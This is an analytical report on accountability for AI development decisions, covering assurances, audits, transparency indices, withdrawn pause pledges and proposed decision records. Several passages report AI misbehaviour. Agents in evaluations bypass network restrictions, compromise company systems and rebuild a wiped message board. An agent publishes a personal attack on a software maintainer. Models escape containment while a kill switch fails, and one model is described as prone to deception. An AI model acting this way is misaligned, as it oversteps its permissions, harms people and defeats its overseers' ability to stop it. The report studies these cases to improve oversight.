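# Inspectable Authority and Accountability in Decisions Made by Powerful AI Systems

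## What accountability for an AI decision requires

Companies decide which artificial intelligence systems to train, how to use them internally and when to release them. Once in use, the systems also make decisions as they write software, send messages, screen job applicants and change bookings, often with nobody watching each step. Both kinds of decision can harm people who had no say in them. Accountability means that somebody outside the decision can find out who made it and why, and can make them answer for it.

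This report refers repeatedly to four parties. A developer trains an AI model. A deployer, such as a bank or hospital, uses a model in its own work or services. A user gives the system a task. An affected person experiences the consequences, sometimes without knowing that an AI system was involved. The most capable general-purpose models at any given time are called frontier models. Many of the harder cases involve AI agents, which pursue a task over many steps and act through tools such as email, code or payments.

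### Bovens's definition

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Mark Bovens, 2007) traces the word "accountability" to bookkeeping. In 1085 William I of England required property holders to render a count of what they possessed, and royal agents listed the results in the Domesday Books. Citizens now expect the authorities to account to them instead. Bovens thought the word had become a "dustbin filled with good intentions", and proposed a narrow definition that an observer could check against the facts.

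Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

The actor can be one official or a whole organisation. The forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office, a superior or a journalist. It must be a specific person or body, because nobody is obliged to examine an explanation addressed to the world at large, but it need not be the actor's superior, and courts seldom are. The duty to explain may rest on law or on informal expectation, as long as the actor does not feel free to give whatever account it likes. The forum questions both the adequacy of the information and the actor's conduct, and its judgement may well be favourable.

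Consequences include fines, a minister's resignation, bad publicity and a veto over the decision itself. Bovens avoided the word "sanctions" because ombudsmen in many countries secure redress even though they cannot punish anyone. Sometimes one body exposes the problem and another imposes the consequence, as when an audit office reveals waste and parliament then pressures the minister.

Scholars have disagreed about whether the definition of accountability should include consequences. Some would limit it to reporting, justifying and debating. Bovens included consequences, arguing that the possibility of a sanction, even an unused one, separates being held to account from the "non-committal provision of information". A duty to explain and justify without consequences is called answerability. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction for AI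 companies. They write that a written record of who approved a model gives outsiders answerability, but that "the name is decoration" if the record can change nothing.

Bovens treated open government as necessary for accountability but not sufficient, because transparency gives a forum information without requiring any forum to examine it. A decision is inspectable when someone other than its maker can examine the evidence, authority and reasons behind it. Publishing a large volume of material does not ensure this. A developer could publish two hundred pages about a model's abilities and still leave readers unable to tell why it released the model.

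*When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) found that public documents about AI agents describe tool access and monitoring clearly much more often than ways to step in, check results independently, or undo or contest mistakes. The study reviewed 63 documents, 46 of them research papers. Access to tools was clear in 40 documents and monitoring traces in 37. The point at which anyone could step in was clear in 6, the independence of whoever checked the result in 4, the means of undoing a mistake in 2, and a way to contest a mistake in 1. Shi and DiFranzo chose documents rich in technical detail, so the sample is not representative. Some controls may also exist that no public document describes, though outsiders have little other evidence to go on.

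### Decisions about AI systems and decisions by them

Between May and July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in internal training and security evaluations bypassed network restrictions and compromised parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of another company, Hugging Face. No human directed the individual steps. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that OpenAI wiped a message board the agents had been using, and that the agents built a new one within days of the evaluations restarting. Restarting the evaluations was a decision about AI systems made by people inside a company, and anyone could in principle ask them why they made it.

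*No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) examines an AI agent's decision to publish a personal attack on a maintainer of matplotlib, a popular software library. The maintainer had rejected a code change offered by the agent, which was built on OpenClaw, an open-source agent program. The agent then wrote and published the attack too quickly for any human overseer to intervene. It had been posting under a human-seeming identity on several sites, and for more than a week nobody could identify the person operating it. The maintainer estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side.

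In practice the two kinds are connected, because someone started that agent. If a record survives, the agent's decision can be traced back to decisions people made.

How much of a decision's trail each party can follow depends on its role. A developer knows how it trained and tested a model and has records or memories of its internal arguments about it, but may know little about what happens after another firm deploys it. The deployer sets the instructions and permissions and can keep logs, but it takes most of the training on trust. A user typically sees a request and a result, and Shi and DiFranzo point out that a concise result can hide the step where the decisive action occurred. The affected person may see only the outcome. In one of their examples, a booking agent cancels the travel of another passenger, who never gave it any instruction.

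More logging alone would not help that passenger. A full technical log might expose other people's data, and a passenger could do little with it. According to Shi and DiFranzo, such a person needs to know what action involved them, what authority was claimed for it, which organisation is responsible and how to seek a correction. A developer tracing a fault needs every step and exception. Shi and DiFranzo therefore recommend separate views for different audiences, all linked to the same identifier for the action, so that the simple version can be traced back to the full one.

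### The problem of many hands

Thirty-seven seconds after the first Ariane 5 rocket launched in June 1996, a software routine crashed and set off the failures that destroyed it. The routine served to keep the rocket balanced on the ground and had no purpose after lift-off. Direct losses came to about $370 million. Kroll (2020), in *Accountability in Computer Systems*, describes how the inquiry spread responsibility across programmers, designers, requirements engineers, test engineers and project managers. Many of them could have exposed the fault, and each had attended to their own part of the project. Nobody on the development team answered for the loss individually. (Kroll adds that this was not necessarily a failure of accountability, since the European Space Agency was plainly responsible as a body and changed its engineering practices.)

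So many people contribute to what an organisation does that it becomes hard, even in principle, to say who is responsible for the result. Political scientists call this the problem of many hands, after Dennis Thompson's *The Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). Frontier AI models raise the same problem, since at least as many people contribute to one as to a rocket.

Investigators are tempted to take two shortcuts. One is to let a leader "take responsibility", which in political organisations usually has few consequences for the leader and often ends the search for those responsible. The other is for a court to hold the organisation responsible and leave its members alone. Bovens recognised this as the practical route because the court does not have to work out which official did what. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, accepts fining organisations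 but objects to holding only the organisation responsible, because then either every member is equally to blame or every member is excused.

Thompson's alternative begins with a narrower description of what went wrong. Nobody caused the whole of the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, but particular people skipped the usual precautions in drilling the well. *Designing Responsibility* (2017) also rejects the excuse that someone else would have done the same thing anyway. This excuse shifts responsibility onto the other people who would have acted, but each of them could use it too, and then nobody would be responsible. AI companies could make the same excuse, since their leaders have said publicly that none of them can slow down alone. That may be true, but it would not excuse a particular release.

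Thompson concedes that the harm usually exceeds the sum of the blame an investigator can assign to individuals. He therefore makes some of the responsibility about preventing future failures. After a failure, an independent inquiry separates individual errors from structural defects, and the organisation then appoints specific overseers to monitor the structure and change it or recommend changes. If the structure fails again, it is clear who must answer for it. Thompson acknowledges that this means "creating more hands", with more precisely defined duties. He also expects these roles to be hard to fill, because overseers need both independence and inside knowledge that mostly comes from closeness to the people they oversee.

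The American commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 chose not to assign blame to individuals, so its report relied on phrases such as "information was not shared". Thompson objects on practical grounds that a reader who wanted to redesign the offices concerned could not tell from such a sentence whose office was responsible.

### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that machines which learn can leave no one responsible, whereas the problem of many hands leaves too many candidates. He started from the principle that it is fair to hold people responsible only for what they control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose among alternatives. This principle is easy to apply to ordinary machines. The operator is responsible for the results while the machine behaves as the manufacturer specified, because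 the operator knew what to expect, and the manufacturer is responsible when the machine departs from the specification.

A learning machine changes its own rules of behaviour as it is used. Matthias imagined a lift system that adapts to traffic in an office tower. One day it keeps an executive waiting for half an hour, and the missed meeting loses a good deal of money. The manufacturer can reply that it could neither predict nor prevent this, because the lift had altered its own settings since delivery. The building's operator gave no faulty command either, so it looks unjust to blame either party. Matthias did not think society would give up such machines, and concluded that it would have to face this gap in responsibility. His examples now look dated, but he also relied on features that present-day models share. A neural network contains no list of what it has learned for a programmer to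 look up, and an agent acts out of its maker's sight.

*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) divides later writers on the subject into fatalists, who think the gap cannot be resolved, and deflationists, who expect existing institutions to absorb it, with various proposals for repair in between. The most useful reply here is Deborah Johnson's *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2014). She separates two choices that Matthias treated as one: whether to operate a machine that nobody can fully predict, and whether to accept an arrangement in which nobody answers for it. Nothing in the technology settles the second choice. Strict liability already makes people answer for outcomes they could not control, and engineers owe professional duties for dangerous products. Matthias came close to conceding the point in a footnote, where he allowed that the lift's maker might be responsible for selling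 lifts of that type without proper warning of the dangers, even though nobody controlled the half-hour wait.

On this view, the gap comes from how institutions divide responsibility, and they can close it by assigning duties before the AI system runs, for instance by naming who is responsible for each decision.

Nguyen and colleagues are less hopeful. They drew on 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals to list 20 conditions under which, they argue, no amount of effort achieves accountability while the existing set-up persists. They found 17 of the 20 in the OpenClaw case, including a chain of software developers, model providers and plugin authors joined by a licence that disclaims liability. Their argument does not really contradict Johnson's, because people made the set-up and could replace it, but it suggests that closing an accountability gap may take more than naming a responsible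 person.

According to *The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026), when a system produces decisions faster than people can verify them, people continue to approve them formally, but nobody both authorises and understands them. A duty assigned in advance then falls on someone who cannot perform it. Kroll notes that accidents in autonomous systems already tend to be attributed to the "human error" of people who had little real control. An organisation in this position cannot claim that a person checked each decision unless it slows the flow of decisions. Otherwise, it can make someone answer for them in bulk or accept the system's autonomy together with the liability.

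### Why timing matters

Bovens classed accountability as retrospective, meaning that actors explain themselves after the fact. It shapes conduct beforehand mainly through anticipation, since an official who expects hard questions will act with them in mind. This offers real protection where decisions recur and someone can repair or compensate for the damage, but only weak protection where a single decision cannot be undone. For example, a developer that has published a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, cannot recall the copies. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) makes this point about company liability, which has to shape a deployment before the system acts or else "arrives mainly as a postmortem fact."

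Rosenbacke and colleagues define control as the ability of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and interrupt the action in time to change the outcome. OpenAI's engineers saw some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but understood its wider significance only after an audit in July, although the company had full access to its own systems throughout. This single incident does not establish how long checking usually takes, but it shows that people can have access to evidence for two months without understanding it.

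An AI agent's decision can take effect within seconds. Shi and DiFranzo observe that asking for approval after a payment or message has gone out is too late, and that restoring a code repository does not undo an email already sent. They also oppose requiring approval for every step, because people who face constant prompts get tired and approve without reading. Checks belong before actions that are hard to reverse or that affect people other than the user.

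Explaining oneself before acting is a familiar practice in government. Bovens mentions parliamentary committees that can require ministers to justify their position before a meeting in Brussels, and can make them change it. Denmark's is his example of an active one. This arrangement has an actor, a forum, questions and consequences while the decision is still open. For a frontier model, the equivalent would be a developer explaining a planned release to a body that can block it.

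### What an inspector has to be able to answer

Whether the inspection comes before the decision or after it, an inspector has to be able to answer six questions.

- Who decided? The answer is a person or body with the power to decide, which is a shorter list than everyone who attended the meeting. In the matplotlib case outsiders could not get even this far for over a week.
- On what authority? For a company officer this is a mandate from the organisation. For an agent it is the permission that somebody gave it, with whatever limits they set.
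- On what evidence? The inspector needs what the decision-maker had at the time, including the results that were unwelcome or unclear.
- Who objected, and when? An objection that someone writes down only after the decision could not have changed it.
- Who could have stopped it? Advising a halt is a different power from ordering one, and an order is worth little if no time remained to give it.
- Who answers for it, and to whom? If the only name anyone can produce is the AI system's, nobody does.

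## Why unchecked assurances from developers lose trust

Outsiders who put these questions to an AI developer usually get an assurance, meaning a statement that a system is safe or well governed and any evidence for it. The evidence sometimes runs to hundreds of pages, but often it is one sentence from a spokesperson saying that the company tested the model before release. How much that sentence should persuade anyone depends on whether a developer with an unsafe model would also have said it.

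### What an assurance can tell an outsider

Suppose, for illustration, that 700 of every 1,000 new models are safe, and that every developer announces that its model is safe. An outsider who knows nothing else about a particular model should put the chance that it is safe at 70%. The developer's announcement should not change her estimate, because she would hear it about all 700 safe models and all 300 unsafe ones.

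Now an outside auditor examines all 1,000 models. The audit fails 80% of the unsafe models and, by mistake, 5% of the safe ones, so 665 safe models and 60 unsafe ones pass. About 92% of the models that pass (665 of 725) are therefore safe, compared with only about 13% of those that fail (35 of 275).

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same result:

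odds of safe after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if safe ÷ chance of the evidence if unsafe)

Suppose the odds that a model is safe are 7 to 3 before an audit. A safe model has a 95% chance of passing and an unsafe one has a 20% chance, so a pass multiplies the odds by 4.75, to about 11 to 1. The developer's announcement that the model is safe leaves the odds at 7 to 3, because the developer is equally likely to make it whether the model is safe or unsafe. An audit that every model passes also leaves the odds unchanged.

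| What the outsider learns (illustrative figures) | Chance if the model is safe | Chance if it is unsafe | Belief that it is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer says it is safe | 100% | 100% | 70% |
| It passed an audit that cannot fail anyone | 100% | 100% | 70% |
| It passed an audit that fails 20% of unsafe and 5% of safe models | 95% | 80% | 73% |
| It passed at least one of three audits, each failing 80% of unsafe and 5% of safe models | almost 100% | 49% | 83% |
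| It passed a single audit of that quality | 95% | 20% | 92% |

In the fourth row, a developer can hire up to three auditors, whose mistakes are independent, and publish only a pass. Each audit is as good as the one in the last row, but the published pass is much weaker evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for standard terms of engagement, partly to stop companies shopping for a favourable auditor. Real audits also have unknown error rates, which someone would have to estimate, for instance by giving auditors systems with planted faults. If an auditor has never failed anyone, outsiders have little reason to assume that it could.

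A developer's own words still have some value. A specific claim that others can check is riskier for a developer with something to hide, which is why Rosenbacke and colleagues want "the system is safe" to come with a description of what would show it unsafe. Bad news is also more believable than good news, since a careless company has less reason to volunteer it. In September 2026 OpenAI scrapped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had scored poorly on alignment tests and was more prone to deception than earlier models. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives the company a fair amount of credit but objects that a private company should not be the one making the decision. Anthropic then delayed its latest frontier model by six weeks to build more protection against hacking, according to CyberScoop's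 *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he could extend the delay in January. Both decisions cost money, so they are better evidence of a developer's intentions than a press statement is, but they are weaker evidence about the next model either company releases.

### How much developers disclose

The longest-running measure of what AI companies publish is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities began in 2023. For the third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) gave 13 companies scores out of 100, based on 100 indicators. Thirty-four indicators cover the data, computing power and labour behind a company's flagship model, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover its use afterwards. The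 team asked companies to submit their own reports, gathered the information itself for six that did not, and gave companies a chance to clarify their practices.

The average score in 2025 was 40.69, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. Among the six companies present in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI fell from first and second in 2023 to last and second-to-last in 2025.

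Part of the fall in scores comes from changes in how they were measured. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the team replaced many indicators and set a higher bar for several others. It also added four companies, all of which scored 32 or less. Without those four, the average would be about 49, still nine points below the 2024 figure. Seven of the nine companies scored in both years went down, including Mistral by 37 points, Meta by 29 and OpenAI by 14. The clearest sign of retreat is the drop in the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, which does not depend on the indicators.

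Companies publish many safety tests, but Wan and colleagues found that they say much less about their methods, often too little for outsiders to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests, so readers cannot rule out that a model had in effect already seen the test questions.

AI agents have even thinner documentation. University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes an index of agents, 13 of which the researchers judged to have frontier levels of autonomy. Only four of the 13 had any published safety evaluations. Leon Staufer, the lead author, points out that important behaviour comes from an agent's planning, tools and memory, which a report on the underlying model does not cover.

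A company can score highly on transparency even if its models are unsafe. The indicators include an organisation chart and the stages of a release, but a company could earn nearly every point without naming the person who approved the model.

### Safety reports that came late or not at all

Developers usually give their assurances in a system card or model card, a report that accompanies a new model and describes how the company tested it and what it found. In July 2023, Google and other leading developers promised the White House they would publish such reports for every major public release more powerful than the existing state of the art.

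Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and called it its most capable model yet. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) found that it still had no model card on 9 April. A Google spokesperson said that the model had undergone "pre-release testing" and that a report was "forthcoming", but did not answer when asked whether the British or American government institutes had examined it. Google published a card later that month. OpenAI's card for Deep Research, a research agent, had also arrived weeks after the product.

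OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card and told TechCrunch it would not publish one because the model was not a frontier model. In July xAI also released Grok 4 without a card, although it did consider Grok 4 a frontier model. Nolan (2025) reported that xAI claimed to have run internal evaluations but gave no details. xAI published a card in August. In March 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro alongside a system card that covered only GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI had said that earlier "pro" versions used the same underlying model with more computing time, so the existing tests were a good proxy. This argument is reasonable for many risks, but OpenAI had itself run separate biological tests on the pro version of GPT-5, because extra computing time can raise a model's scores and that model was already close to a danger threshold.

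The replies from Google and xAI fit the first row of the table, since a developer that had tested badly, or had found something alarming, could have given the same ones. Whether a missing report should lower an outsider's estimate depends on why reports go missing. If developers put 1,000 of 2,000 models through the invented audit, chosen without regard to safety, and keep quiet about the 275 that fail, an outsider hears nothing about 1,275 models. Of these, 735 are safe, or about 58%, compared with 70% of all the models. A safe model with no published report therefore looks 12 percentage points less likely to be safe than the average model. In theory this gives every developer with good results a reason to publish. In practice a developer loses little by staying silent if customers buy the model anyway, and nothing if rivals are silent too.

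A card published three weeks after launch may be complete and honest, but nobody outside the developer could have used it to object before the release.

### Promises to pause

A promise about future conduct is harder to fake than a statement about a finished model, provided the developer has to keep it even when that becomes expensive. Anthropic made the best-known promise of this kind in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes how the policy defined capability levels and the protections each one required. Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level.

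Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment to do this unilaterally. An Anthropic executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead." If a careful company stops alone, less careful ones may take the lead, which could leave the world no safer. Earlier versions of the policy had also reserved the right to revise the commitment if other developers did not make similar ones, so Anthropic can fairly say that the commitment was never unconditional.

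Anthropic replaced the pause with duties to plan and report. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for a safety roadmap, risk reports with rules for redaction, external review, and a separate set of commitments that depend on competitors. Anthropic (2026) presented the new measures as a way to increase the "transparency and accountability of our decision-making". They may well do that, but in Bovens's terms, Anthropic strengthened its duty to explain while removing a consequence it had set for itself in advance. It revised the policy three more times by the end of May, and its version history links each revision to a marked-up copy, so readers can at least see what changed.

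In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi reported that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its commitments. Some concluded that safety commitments from any laboratory were now worthless, which goes too far, since a company can keep one promise and abandon another. But the episode is a reason to trust the next unilateral pledge less. If developers can withdraw a pledge as soon as it begins to bind, one that never meant to keep it can make it as easily as one that did.

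The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta as having weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally. By then, Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and the head of Google DeepMind had said he would support a pause. These endorsements all depended on well-resourced competitors in several countries stopping at the same time under verifiable terms, and none specified what would trigger or end a pause, or who would decide.

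Seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators for the institute, and Anthropic came first with a C+. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes, however, that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Their opinions about what counts as adequate are open to argument, but anyone can confirm that pledges were withdrawn by comparing successive published policies. Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the method penalises companies whose model weights anyone can download, and that "open, independently scrutinized models" are a check on a few firms deciding in private what is safe. Open weights do let outsiders test a model without trusting its maker, but outsiders can't learn from them why the company released it. Mistral also finished among the bottom three in the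 transparency index.

### Departures and the November statement

Employees know things that outsiders do not, so their resignations attract attention. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that a first group of researchers left OpenAI and Anthropic with public warnings in February 2026. Jacob Coxon, who worked on the first and largest stage of model training and had also worked at OpenAI, left Anthropic in September. Rosenbacke and colleagues quote his accusation that the companies were "gambling with our lives" in their rush to build AI that improves itself. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken", according to "OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns" (Digital Market Reports, October 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed.

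Robinson's departure bears directly on the value of assurances, because he had been responsible for producing them. People seldom give up a job to make a point they do not believe. But his departure is limited as evidence, because those who resign are not a representative sample of employees, and a resignation letter rarely contains anything a reader can check. Some people who stay at these companies also voice concerns. Evan Hubinger, who leads work at Anthropic on testing whether its alignment methods hold up, stayed, and he put the risk that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and said the company did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence.

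Days after Coxon left, Amodei wrote that the industry must improve frontier models more slowly, and committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent access equivalent to an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the same commitment. So far these are further promises, but if the companies keep them, evaluators will be able to see much of what the departing staff had seen.

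On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web (November 2026) reported in "Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO" that the signatories accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and that the organisers cited the February change of policy. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. Anthropic's published defence of the February change is the argument about competitors. Some signatories want AI development to go faster and others want it to stop, so the statement does not represent a single faction. However, few of them can have had inside access, so the number of signatures adds little to the evidence already public. One signatory, Max Tegmark, chairs the institute that had given Anthropic the best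 grade of any company four months earlier, but that grade was a C+, so the two judgements are compatible.

### Whether disclosure and audits raise trust

People generally say that outside checks would reassure them. *Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 17,193 people in 17 countries, and three in four said they would be more willing to trust AI systems with assurance mechanisms such as independent review and certification. The question was hypothetical, and the accounting firm KPMG, which sells assurance, was a partner in the study. *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) came closer to testing the effect, through interviews with 12 people and a survey of 302 more. A certification label raised both trust and willingness to use AI, whether the stakes were low or high.

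Disclosure has less consistent effects. René Kizilcec (2016), in *How Much Information?*, ran an experiment with 103 students in an online course where classmates graded essays and an algorithm adjusted the grades. Students who got a lower grade than they expected trusted the system less, unless they received a short explanation of how it worked. When the explanation came with the raw grades and the adjustments, these students' trust was lower again. Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The transparency dilemma*, ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants and found each time that people trusted someone less after that person disclosed using AI. In three of the experiments, with students, investors and clients, trust fell by between 16% and 20%. Trust fell further when somebody else exposed the AI use than when the person disclosed it.

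None of these experiments involved a frontier developer publishing its safety results, so it would be rash to apply their percentages to that case. Disclosing that one used AI is also more like a confession than a safety report. The experiments do show that a company cannot count on disclosure to make it more popular, and that a developer that cares mainly about public confidence may have good reason to disclose less.

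Higher trust, which most trust surveys treat as success, can also result from misleading explanations. In *"How do I fool you?"*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) built a deliberately unacceptable system for bail decisions, which used race and gender, and showed explanations of it to 47 law students. Some explanations mentioned race and gender. Others closely matched the system's outputs but replaced race and gender with related factors. Students were nearly ten times as likely to trust the system after seeing one of these misleading explanations.

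### O'Neill on well-placed trust

The philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that we should trust those who deserve it and withhold trust from those who do not. She has opposed the aim of raising trust since her BBC Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust* (2002), and in a 2013 talk, *What we don't understand about trust*, she called it "a stupid aim" because trusting the untrustworthy harms people. Her approach requires judging trustworthiness first, which she breaks into competence, honesty and reliability at a particular task. She might trust a schoolteacher to teach a class but not to drive the school minibus. Similarly, a developer might deserve trust to report software bugs promptly but not to decide alone whether its own model is too dangerous to release.

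O'Neill goes on to argue that nobody can produce trust in other people by working on their feelings, since trust is theirs to give. An institution can, however, give people evidence they are able to check and make itself vulnerable if it turns out to be wrong. Her example is a shop that takes back socks without asking questions. A developer could do something similar by agreeing in advance to publish an auditor's results even if they are bad.

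She also doubted that transparency was a general remedy. Publishing more can overwhelm readers with unsorted information, and officials who know that everything will be public may write more evasively. She thought deception damages trust much more than secrecy does.

The invented audit shows what she is asking for. It raises belief that a model is safe to 92% for models that pass and lowers it to 13% for those that fail. A successful advertising campaign might raise that belief to 92% for all 1,000 models. A survey would then find more trust than after the audit, although 300 of the models would still be unsafe.

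One difficulty with O'Neill's position is that it leaves a lot of work to the person deciding whether to trust. Hardly anyone can read a system card and judge whether the developer tried hard enough to bring out a model's dangerous abilities. Most people will have to rely on a skilled intermediary, and they then need grounds for trusting that intermediary. O'Neill accepts this, and in her Reith Lectures she favours informed and independent inspection over league tables and targets. Relying on intermediaries does make the problem easier, because a few auditors working to common standards are simpler to check than every claim of every developer.

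### What secrecy can justify

Developers give three reasons for withholding information: security, commercial secrets and the danger of the information itself. Each is sound for some material. An account of exactly how a company guards its model weights would help thieves. Rivals could copy details of training methods that were expensive to develop. A complete record of testing a model for biological weapons risks might contain the instructions that the test was meant to keep from people. Brundage and colleagues want much more outside scrutiny, but they agree that many safety details are legitimately confidential, and they therefore conclude that publication alone cannot settle whether a developer deserves trust.

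Google and other companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024. They promised public transparency except where it would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit." Each company decides for itself whether the harm of disclosure is disproportionate. The signatories also agreed to share more detailed material with their home governments, so even under the commitments, a good reason not to publish something did not justify withholding it from everyone.

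Brundage and colleagues describe how auditors could check sensitive material. A few members of an audit team could read the most sensitive documents on the company's premises under a strict non-disclosure agreement, or an AI system could summarise material too sensitive to hand over. The public would get a shortened report. It is hard to argue that no outsider can safely look, because companies already open their books and systems to financial auditors, possible buyers and hired hackers under controlled terms.

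The commercial argument for secrecy deserves the most suspicion, because it covers so much and because only the company can say what a secret is worth. Wan and colleagues found developers most opaque about training data, computing power, and how people use their models and with what effects. Trade secrecy is a plausible reason for withholding some information about training data and computing power, but a weaker reason for withholding general statistics on use and harm. IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can disclose nearly everything it is scored on and stay in business. However, IBM sells mainly to other companies, whose purchasing departments ask for such documents, and it is not competing to build the most capable model. AI21 Labs published the computing power and energy used for its model in 2024 but stopped doing so in 2025, which suggests that habits and competitive pressure matter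 as well as any fixed need for secrecy.

The three reasons don't apply to several of the facts that an inspector needs. Without describing any vulnerabilities, a company can state which tests it ran and when, whether an outside body examined the model before release, who approved the release, and whether anyone objected. When reporters asked Google whether a government institute had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, answering yes or no would not have helped a thief or a competitor. When a document's contents must stay confidential, Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that the company still disclose that the document exists, why it is withholding the contents, and for how long.

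## Records of the decision to train, use or release a model

A decision record states in writing who approved training, using or releasing a model, on what evidence and over whose objections. Each decision has its own record. Rosenbacke and colleagues proposed a format for these records in October 2026, but it is untested. They support the proposal with comparisons to banking, aviation and other fields, which they call illustrations rather than evidence that the same arrangements would work for AI. Three of the four authors disclose that they also work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have an interest in the proposal being adopted.

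### The five fields

The first field is who supplied the evidence. A test result from an outside laboratory deserves more weight than one from a team whose manager has promised a launch date. The source can also change without outsiders noticing. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* describes how OpenAI broke up its preparedness team after dissolving two other safety groups. Anyone comparing the records of releases before and after that change would see that different people had produced the evidence.

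The second field records who objected to the decision beforehand, what they said, and whether the decision-maker accepted, overrode or ignored the objection. An objector's pay and promotion must not depend on the decision going through. Rosenbacke and colleagues want objectors to be protected like workers on a Toyota production line, any of whom can pull a cord to stop the factory without being punished.

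The third is the name of the person who decided. They must be senior enough to answer for the decision, and the company must not be able to erase the record by replacing them. If they overrode a warning, the record shows it. Naming them is meant to stop a committee from obscuring who was responsible, but it does not make them liable for everything the institution got wrong.

The fourth field records whether anyone could still stop the decision and, separately, whether anyone could undo it. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off, but it cannot take back emails that the model's agents have sent. It can halt a training run and delete the result. Once it has published the weights, it can neither stop others from using the model nor undo the release.

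The last field stays empty at first, and someone must later record what happened there. A sufficiently serious outcome triggers a public review of the decision and the conditions in which the company made it.

### Four tests of an answer

Rosenbacke and colleagues also want developers to tell the public who inside the company can stop a system, who outside it checks the decision, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check. They expect fluent but empty replies, so they require each answer to include a named person, a date, a number that someone else could measure, and a stop procedure that somebody has used or tested under independent observation.

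The answer "Our safety committee reviews every model" fails all four tests. This invented answer passes them: "Since 1 June, Ann Reed has had the power to halt any training run. She has reviewed 14 runs, changed three after objections and halted none. Outside observers watched her halt a trial run on 9 June." A company that has never used or tested a stop can still pass the fourth test by admitting it.

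The number of stops is a poor measure of supervision, because frequent stops may mean either that the supervisors are alert or that the work reaching them is bad. Rosenbacke and colleagues think the most informative figure is the number of decisions that changed after a challenge, before a stop was needed.

OpenAI's experience in 2026 supports the fourth test. In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused frontier training efforts after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons for concern, the Hugging Face incident and early signs that its coming model Astra might reach the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. But when a model got out of a restricted training environment in September, the kill switch failed, according to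 TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). By November the company had a system that halts a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, as 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) reported. Outsiders could measure that time, but it doesn't include how long a person takes to notice the problem and give the order, which was far longer in the Hugging Face case.

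### Writing it down first

Rosenbacke and colleagues want the reasons for a decision recorded before anyone acts on it, because people who write them down after a release already know how it went. If nothing bad happened, thin evidence looks adequate, and if something did, people remember having had doubts. They make a similar point about medical trials, where researchers register in advance what will count as success, because otherwise "the pass mark moves to wherever the result landed." Writing the record first also means that the decision-maker has to answer objections while the decision can still be changed.

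The date a developer puts on its own record is weak evidence of when the record was written. If the developer gave a copy to an outside party before the release, that party could confirm that the record existed by then.

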